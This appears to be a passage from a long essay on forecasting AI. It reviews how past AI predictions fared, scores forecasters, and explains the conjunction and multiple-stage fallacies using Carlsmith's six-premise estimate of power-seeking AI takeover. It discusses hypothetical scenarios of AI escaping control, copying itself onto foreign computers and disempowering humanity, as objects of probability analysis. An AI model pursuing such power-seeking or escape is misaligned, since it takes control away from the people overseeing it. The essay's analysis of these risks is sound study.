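| *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Prediction markets and computing-power models, early 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
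| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The first and last rows of the table are 89 years apart. The answers to the two survey questions differ by 69 years, which leaves 20 between the AI Futures Project's date and the survey's earlier one. Definitions also explain part of this remaining gap, because AI research doesn't involve physical work such as repairing a roof, which "every task" presumably includes. But the group also gives roughly even odds that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028. The addition of physical work can't easily account for the two decades between that forecast and the survey's answer.

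Some of the remaining gap may reflect the age of the survey, which predates three years of rapid progress. Its respondents put the "every task" date 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation 48 years earlier, than respondents to a similar survey had the year before. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Compared with these shifts, the AI Futures Project's revisions don't look unusually large.

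The forecasts are also less independent than they look in a table. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo chose his 5-month doubling time for uplift partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher. Yet people who share definitions, data and a model can still disagree widely. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

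## How past predictions about AI turned out

People have been predicting the future of AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed, so we can check those predictions. Claims about what machines could one day do have mostly held up, but claims about when have often been badly wrong, because progress was slower than people expected in the last century and faster in recent years. Conditional claims, such as Good's that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion, remain mostly untested because nobody has built such a machine.

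### Early dates

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. No machine could do a plumber's job by 1985, and none can today. Simon was right that a computer could win at chess, and machines may yet do all human work, but both his dates were decades too early.

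Good was more careful. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. None was, but his wording allowed for that. "More probably than not" could mean 55% or 95%. At 55%, his Brier score would be 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 of someone who says 50% about everything, and at 95% it would be 0.90.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030, so part of his forecast is still open. A defender could also argue that the means existed by 2023 but nobody had yet made full use of them. The newsletter Telling the Future reviewed the forecast in autumn 2026 and could not say whether we were approaching the event Vinge had in mind.

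Yudkowsky's early timelines were less accurate. In about 2001, he and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute guessed that their own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was in his early twenties, and he later disowned most of what he had written by then. He has since mostly avoided naming years.

These were part of a wider pattern. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, described repeated cycles since the 1950s in which people funded AI because of optimistic predictions, then withdrew their money when the results disappointed them. She blamed this partly on how little people understand intelligence. She listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved harder to develop than expected. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people were soon chatting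 with it. Mitchell was right about the past, but we can't tell from decades of disappointment with a technology how much longer it will continue to disappoint.

### Ninety-five predictions

Famous failures are a poor sample of past predictions because they are selected for their fame. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. When a forecaster had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it.

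The predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart, so many had to be badly wrong. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever decade it was made in. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI followed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also tested Kevin Kelly's suggestion that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found that it didn't hold. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave dates within five years of it.

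A constant predicted wait of about twenty years looks like a sign that people pick a comfortable number, but such forecasts can also be consistent. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress through steady work and money, from "insight", meaning new ideas that nobody can schedule. Suppose that AI requires one insight, which has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within the next twenty years is then 50% in 1970 and, if it has not arrived by 1990, still 50% in that year. Someone who extrapolates a trend, however, should expect the wait to shrink as the years pass. Sixty years without success would count somewhat against the insight model too, since it gives that outcome only a one in eight chance.

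The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs. This came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data contained no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Good himself therefore each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

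| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their predictions seem to differ. This doesn't show that AGI researchers know more than others, because people who think AGI is two decades away are more likely to choose a career building it.

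AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that this kind of selection makes median predicted dates about two decades earlier, and that the greater publicity given to near dates adds less than another decade. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s supports the view that well-publicized predictions were unrepresentative. Most of the computer scientists he asked did not expect human-level AI within forty years, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala's method counts such a survey as one prediction, with the same weight as a single enthusiast's.

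### Forecasting tournaments

In 2021, forecasters began to underestimate AI progress instead of overestimating it. That year the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on AI benchmarks. They expected the best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to rise from 44% to 57.1% within a year. It reached 67.5% (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected about 13% and the result was about 50%.

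The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was far larger. It brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others superforecasters, who had earned the title through accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI tests:

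| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So general pessimism about new technology doesn't explain their mistakes about AI.

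Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat the rule that extended the trend.

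Yudkowsky had also stated odds on the olympiad. In November 2021 he was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother AI progress than Yudkowsky did. They looked for events they would predict differently and found few. One was whether an AI would be capable of winning gold at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at no more than 8% and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%. Christiano published both figures in February 2022.

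By Bayes' theorem, the gold-medal result of July 2025 should shift the odds between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views by a factor of at least two. This is modest evidence, and someone who began by thinking the two views equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. Neither forecast was good. Yudkowsky's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.71 at 16%, Christiano's 0.85 at 8%, and the superforecasters' 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the olympiad's hardest problem, which the gold-medal systems of 2025 failed to solve.

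### The expert panel

In 2025 the same institute began monthly surveys of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were far below what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

The panel's early forecasts about benchmarks have mostly been too low. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems.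 GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than the four leading models combined had solved when the panel answered, so the jump was less impressive than it looks in percentages.

The panel's next miss involved a larger test. In spring 2026, experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos while the survey was still open. The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, which would take under six months at the recent pace.

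Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, AI solved one in September 2026.

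Todd thinks his forecasts were wrong partly because he treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Under the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, a model whose capability grows at a steady rate might score 2%, 10%, 38%, 77% and 95% at equal intervals. A forecaster who saw the first two scores and added another 8 points would predict 18% next, but the model would score 38%. In early 2025, Todd was also unsure whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one.

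Experts don't underestimate everything, though. Todd and most of the panel correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster who writes for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks but much too pessimistic about revenue.

### The heads of AI companies

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. The record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that collects high-profile public predictions. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, the one about an olympiad gold medal. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's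 that AI would soon write 90% of code.

The website and Todd differ partly because they score forecasts differently. The website marks a forecast as a failure if it misses its deadline, while Todd asks how late it was. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Telling the Future reports that by May 2026 Anthropic said its models were writing 80% of its own new code. Amodei had missed his deadline, but at his own company he was less wrong than people who had dismissed the idea. He did not make clear whose code he meant, so it is uncertain whether he was also wrong by a wide margin about the rest of the world.

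### What sceptics said would fail

Sceptics have been right before. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the programs of his day, which followed explicit rules, would not lead to human-like intelligence, and research on them did stall. Armstrong and two colleagues examined his criticism and four other famous predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

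Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of language models, has been much more specific than most sceptics. In a 2020 essay, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, he asked GPT-2 how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another, and it answered five. He argued that a system trained to predict words doesn't build a reliable picture of what it describes, and that more data would not fix this. In 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Alexander, arguing with him that year, predicted that larger models would stop making mistakes like the one about the trophies, and they did.

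Pinker gave a similar example in a February 2023 interview with the *Harvard Gazette*. He had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and it replied that it had no information about noon. Pinker concluded that it didn't grasp that people live for continuous stretches of time, because no text had ever spelled this out. Later models answer such questions easily. Alexander, who is not a neutral source, also quotes Pinker as doubting in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially".

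Developers could have trained later models on these questions, which were well known by then, but that can't explain the models' success on new olympiad problems. It is more likely that Marcus and Pinker had found real weaknesses but were wrong to think them permanent. A critic who infers that a model's successors will share its failures needs a theory of why they would, and Marcus's and Pinker's theories predicted more lasting failures than we have seen.

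Marcus was more accurate when he predicted which problems would persist. In December 2022 he wrote that GPT-4 would still make foolish errors, state falsehoods fluently and fall well short of AGI, and all three predictions held when it came out three months later. He still maintains that language models are untrustworthy and that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, since leading models still make things up. But it is also hard to refute, because even a system that made 99% fewer errors would still make some.

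In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things he thought AI would not do by 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Musk didn't take it. AI systems can already convert many proofs, but not all, and robots still can't cook in unfamiliar kitchens. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted a later bet on ten tasks. Brundage loses $20,000 if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus loses $2,000 otherwise. Those terms are fair to Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning.

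Not all of Marcus's recent forecasts look good. Todd reports that in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid advances in mathematics, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Pinker has made fewer dated predictions that can be checked. He still maintains that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, which is true of every system, including people, and will remain true however capable AI becomes.

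### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, when GPT-3 was the most capable language model open to the public, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong. It described the next five years of AI year by year, and he offered it as his median guess. Few people in 2021 expected everything he predicted: that chatbots would become popular, that companies would spend over $100 million training a single model, that people would get better results by having models work through problems in several steps, and that governments would restrict the sale of AI chips. The United States imposed such restrictions in October 2022.

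Some of his dates were too late. In the story, AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta announced a strong AI player in November 2022. He expected the era of AI assistants to begin in 2026, but by then millions of people had been using them for years. His largest error was about AI propaganda and censorship, which he covered at length and thought would split the internet into separate ideological territories. There is plenty of AI propaganda, but nothing on that scale has happened.

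Kokotajlo's 2021 story is hard to score. He wrote about "bureaucracies" of models that call on one another, and a generous reader can match this to the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, the teams of agents of 2026, or both. We also remember his story because it did well, and have forgotten most of the others written that year. But he published in advance and gave specific years, so chance is unlikely to explain all of his correct predictions. Readers can't correct for his errors by shifting every date in the same direction, because some of his 2021 dates were too late, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, according to its authors' own grades.

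### From benchmarks to civilisation

Forecasting records like the 2022 tournament's contain few independent cases. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake on its four AI questions instead of four separate ones, because all four outcomes happened as a result of developers training larger language models with better methods. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about one in 43.

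Correcting today's forecasts for past errors also requires choosing which errors to use. Dates for human-level AI from the 1960s to the 1990s were too early, which suggests adding decades to the panel's current median of 2050. Benchmark forecasts since 2021 were too low, which suggests subtracting some years. Both corrections could be right about different things. If the tests cover only the easier part of the work, people can underestimate how fast AI will improve at them and still expect it to do the rest too soon. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with research inside OpenAI and Google suggests that the tests do cover only the easier part, at least for now.

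Even careful surveys can describe their results inaccurately. The LEAP panel had to judge whether a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress would best match the world in 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. If AI advanced much faster than in the rapid scenario, that scenario would still be the closest match, although it had not come true. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

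The tournament's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose views about humanity's long-term future deserved trust. They found almost no correlation between accuracy and worry about catastrophe, and the most accurate quarter of participants were as worried as the least accurate quarter. This is a weak test, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants were too similar in accuracy for a relationship to be easy to detect. The questions due in 2030 should provide more evidence. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

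Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark results would leave most of a forecast about civilisation untested. A gold medal at the olympiad is evidence about claim 3 of the core argument, since a machine that is good at mathematics can probably help with AI research. But it is weak evidence about such a machine's goals, or about how governments and companies would respond to it. Todd and most of the panel badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but correctly predicted that the economy would carry on much as before. If they had seen the mathematics results in advance, their forecasts for the economy might well have been worse.

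## Long chains of reasoning and detailed scenarios

People usually defend a forecast about civilisation by reasoning through a series of steps, or by telling a story in which each event leads to the next. Both methods combine many claims, and people make predictable mistakes when they combine probabilities. These mistakes can make a future look more or less likely than it is.

### Why details persuade

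Two things can't both happen more often than either of them happens. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A).

The rule holds whether or not A and B are related. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The experts rated the narrower event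 more than three times as likely as the broader one that included it. Students made a similar mistake when they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned over a thousand people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

Different forecasters answered the two questions about the Soviet Union, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland could reasonably have given a higher figure because the question reminded them of a way that relations might collapse. In that case, the others had failed to think of it, even though they were professional forecasters and Poland was under martial law at the time.

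The fallacy also appears when the same people compare both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right. When the researchers gave the age to a second, unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the mistake. This suggests that much of the effect came from the link between age and heart attacks, which made the longer statement a better story.

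Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. Suppose an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance, and relations would break down after 40% of such invasions. The chance of both is 0.4%, but a forecaster who pictures the invasion will have the 40% in mind and estimate too high.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. If he is right, forecasters may be able to avoid these errors by counting cases. For example, a forecaster can imagine a thousand possible versions of 1983 and count the ones in which relations break down. The versions that also contain an invasion are a subset of these, so they can't outnumber the full set.

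Adding detail to a story about AI can make it more convincing but less probable. Suppose that in 2029 a Chinese company nearly catches up with its American rival, the American company skips its safety tests, its new model escapes, and the model shuts down an electricity grid. If these steps have chances of 30%, 50%, 20% and 10%, each given the ones before, the whole story has a 0.3% chance. The simpler claim that an escaped AI will shut down a grid in 2029 sounds less convincing because it doesn't explain how, but it must be at least as probable, since it includes this story and every other way that could happen.

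Rationalists have long warned each other about this. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes the Istanbul experiment, and in *Burdensome Details* he asks how someone telling a story about a future arms race knows that China will be involved.

### Pinker's charge and Carlsmith's six premises

Pinker thinks the community ignores this lesson when it reasons about AI. In a 2023 exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, he accused people who fear AI of adding one dubious assumption to another until their reasoning has no basis in experience. He wrote that their deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain", and that they overlook the countless unforeseen nuisances of the real world. The blog Marginal Revolution quoted the exchange approvingly in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*.

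An argument's length alone is a poor guide to its reliability. A conclusion that depends on ten premises, each 99% likely given the earlier ones, is about 90% likely, while one that depends on three premises at 50% is 12.5% likely. A critic therefore has to say which premises are doubtful and whether the conclusion depends on them. The core argument, for example, doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Unforeseen problems could ruin an AI's plan to take over, but they could also ruin a company's plan to keep its AI under control.

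Pinker's criticism applies to writers who list plausible steps and then treat the conclusion as established. A reader who finds each of ten steps 80% likely may feel fairly convinced at the end, but should give the whole chain only about an 11% chance of being true. Writers can avoid this mistake by assigning a probability to each step and multiplying the probabilities.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns of the table show the effect of raising each estimate by ten percentage points, with the sixth capped at 99%.

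| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far | Ten points higher | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such AI | 80% | 52% | 90% | 67.5% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 33.8% |
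| Some of these systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% | 25.3% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 12.7% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% | 99% | 12.5% |

The two 40% estimates lower the final probability most, and without them it would be 32%. Carlsmith was unsure about the third premise partly because he expected testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone released them. He was unsure about the fifth because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is still far from the end of human control. He thought early failures might lead to new laws, product recalls or international agreements.

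Raising every estimate by ten points more than doubles the total, though a change that small hardly counts as a change of mind about any single premise. Lowering every estimate by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's own estimates were similarly unstable. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. His note gave only the new total, but the table shows that small changes across the premises would be enough to explain the revision.

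Carlsmith's estimate is hard to reconcile with Pinker's description, because multiplying the probabilities meant that every premise he doubted lowered the total. He still considered the result alarming. He also shared some of Pinker's unease, writing that the argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future generally turn out wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed.

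### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. The multiplication is valid, but the result will be wrong if the person doesn't estimate each probability assuming the earlier stages succeeded, or forgets that the event could happen without some of the stages.

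A standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's campaign in August 2015. Silver described six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the next year. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong, but his method had a flaw that was visible in advance.

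Suppose that Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before the campaign, his chance of surviving any particular stage was 50%. If the stages were unrelated, his chance of surviving all six would be

0.5⁶ = 1.6%.

But a strong candidate is strong at every stage, so the correct figure is

(0.5 × 0.9⁶) + (0.5 × 0.1⁶) = 26.6%.

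The answer is 17 times higher, although the chance of surviving any single stage, taken alone, is still 50%. Surviving the first stage raises the probability that Trump is strong from 50% to 90%, and his chance of surviving the second from 50% to 82%. If he survives the second stage too, his chance of surviving the third is 89%.

Correlation can also lower the probability that two events both happen. If they are unrelated and each has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%. But suppose the first is an AI disaster that frightens governments into strict controls, and those controls reduce the chance of the second, a larger disaster, to 20%. The chance of both is then 10%. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises may be related in this way, since the damage in the fourth could provoke a response that prevents the outcome in the fifth.

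In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each of n stages a probability of around 50%, so the final estimate will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and he noted that Carlsmith's 5% fell between the two. Soares also thought that if the first few stages happened just as someone had described them in advance, we should trust that person's description of the later stages much more.

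Carlsmith had foreseen the objection and tried a version with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, so using fewer stages did not raise his answer towards 12.5%. This is a weak test, because he already knew the longer version's result and had tried to make his figures consistent. Soares's own estimates came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, which he took as a sign that he hadn't fully adjusted for the earlier stages either.

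The 5% and 69% figures come from the same six premises, so the number of stages can't explain most of the gap between them. Soares gave 90% to the third premise and 95% to the fifth, while Carlsmith gave each 40%. They disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe and how well the world would respond to failures, and correct arithmetic can't settle either question.

Carlsmith also replied that some arguments do require many separate things to be true, and gave the example of winning the lottery shortly before being struck by lightning in the jaws of a shark. In his view, a good argument includes whatever links its premises as a separate premise, as the calculation above does with Trump's strength as a candidate. For AI, he found it hard to say what that link would be. The difficulty of making AI safe doesn't seem to depend much on when it arrives. But our beliefs about the two could still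 be linked, because if Yudkowsky proved right about one, we would have more reason to trust him about the other.

An estimate can also be wrong because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's total covers only futures in which all six premises hold, so it is a lower limit on the risk from AI that seeks power. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. Carlsmith thought routes like this might add a percentage point or two. Soares suspected they and the other problems added much more.

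### Calm futures are conjunctions too

If any one of Carlsmith's premises is false, the catastrophe he describes doesn't happen, which makes safety look like the easy outcome. Soares answered by describing survival as a chain instead. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take the problem seriously. If these conditions have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse these numbers. He wanted to show that a person who appears equally cautious at every step can reach a frightening answer as easily as a reassuring one.

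Carlsmith replied that the weak point is the claim that we need all three. Even with less than twenty years, a competent research community might solve an easy problem in time. Soares had objected to Carlsmith's route to catastrophe on the same grounds, that the outcome could come about in other ways.

A forecast that nothing unusual will happen also combines many claims, which are easy to miss because each is only that some event won't occur. Someone who expects 2050 to look much like today is predicting no world war, no pandemic far worse than COVID, no collapse of the financial system, no transformative AI and none of several other upheavals. If there are eight of these, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is only 43%. Most of the remaining 57% doesn't involve AI, so this is not an argument for expecting an AI catastrophe. But someone who assumes that nothing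 unusual will happen, and asks for evidence only from people who disagree, makes the same mistake of not multiplying the probabilities.

Optimistic forecasts often depend on long chains as well. Amodei's prediction of a century of biological progress within a decade assumes that powerful AI exists. Anyone estimating the chance of that progress also has to multiply by the chances that such AI arrives, that it does what people want, and that laboratories and regulators can keep up. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people overestimate how likely such plans are to succeed, because each step is likely to succeed and each of the many possible failures seems unlikely. A plan with seven steps, each with a 90% chance of success if the earlier steps succeed, has about a 48% chance of succeeding.

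A calm future may require many things to go right or only one, depending on what causes the calm. If AI stops improving, that alone could prevent a takeover. If AI keeps improving, developers have to stay in control year after year. A 2% chance of losing control each year leaves about a 60% chance of avoiding it for 25 years. A forecaster who gives a single probability to "AI turns out fine" has combined these two cases, and new evidence that AI is still improving should lead them to give more weight to the second, harder case.

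### What scenarios are good for

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost certain to get some details wrong. Thirty details that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have only about a 4% chance of all coming true. Pointing out one unlikely detail is therefore a weak criticism, because *AI 2027* does not depend on every detail being right. The important quantity is the combined probability of all similar futures, which readers cannot judge from the story's polish or from one flaw in it.

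Writing a scenario can still reveal contradictions that are easy to miss in a general argument. An author who claims that a million AI researchers will be at work by a certain month has to say where their computers come from, who pays for the electricity and what rival companies are doing in the meantime. If no version of the story is consistent, that is a good reason to doubt the forecast. Finding a version with no apparent contradiction supports only the claim that the forecast could come true.

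Scenarios are also useful for making plans. A hospital can rehearse for a power cut without knowing how likely one is, and may find that its spare generator has no fuel. The rehearsal would help whether a storm, a cyberattack or a strike caused the power cut. Similarly, a government could work through a month-long scenario in which an AI system copies itself onto foreign computers, and find out whether any official has the authority to order a data centre to shut down. Rehearsing several very different scenarios is better than rehearsing one, because people who rehearse only one tend to prepare for its details.

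Tversky and Kahneman accept these uses, writing that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but that relying mainly on them to estimate probabilities can be highly misleading. The bounds follow from the conjunction rule. A forecaster who put the probability of an invasion of Poland and a break in relations at 0.47% would have to put the break itself at 0.47% or more, or else lower the estimate for the scenario. The rule doesn't determine which estimate to change.

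### Checking a chain

Forecasters can catch some of these errors by writing down a probability for the whole event before they split it into parts. In 2023, superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's six premises. Their median answers to the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median answer for all six together was 1%. Part of the difference may come from combining many people's answers, since the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. But a single forecaster whose two figures differ that much has made a mistake in at least one of them.

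Counting only the independent premises often explains the gap. For example, "companies will race each other" would help to cause both "companies will cut back on testing" and "companies will release systems they don't fully understand", so someone who assumes the first should think the other two much more likely than they would otherwise. One way to judge a later premise is to picture a world where the earlier ones have already come true, and ask what people there would know that we don't.

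The forecaster should also list other routes to the same outcome, and routes to the opposite one. If someone has thought of five ways for AI to escape human control but only one way for people to keep it, the difference may reflect what they have read more than how likely each outcome is.

When the two figures still disagree, neither is automatically better. Suppose a forecaster's first answer was 20% and the probabilities of her premises multiply to 5%. She can recheck the premises with the lowest estimates by asking whether she would bet at those odds if the earlier premises had come true. If she would, and she can find no other routes to the outcome that account for the difference, she should lower the 20%.

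## Probabilities for events without precedent

A forecast that has been broken into premises still needs a probability for each one, and some premises concern things that have never happened. When Carlsmith estimated the chance that an AI takeover would succeed, he had no past takeovers to count. So it isn't obvious what a number like "10% chance of extinction" means, or whether governments should pay attention to it.

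### What a p(doom) of 10% means

An insurer who gives young drivers a 10% chance of an accident is reporting a frequency. Nobody can report a frequency for human extinction, so someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% is stating a credence, or degree of confidence. They are as confident of doom as they would be of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten balls. We can normally check a credence by asking whether the person would rather win a prize if the event happens or if the red ball is drawn. This test fails for extinction because nobody would be alive to receive the prize.

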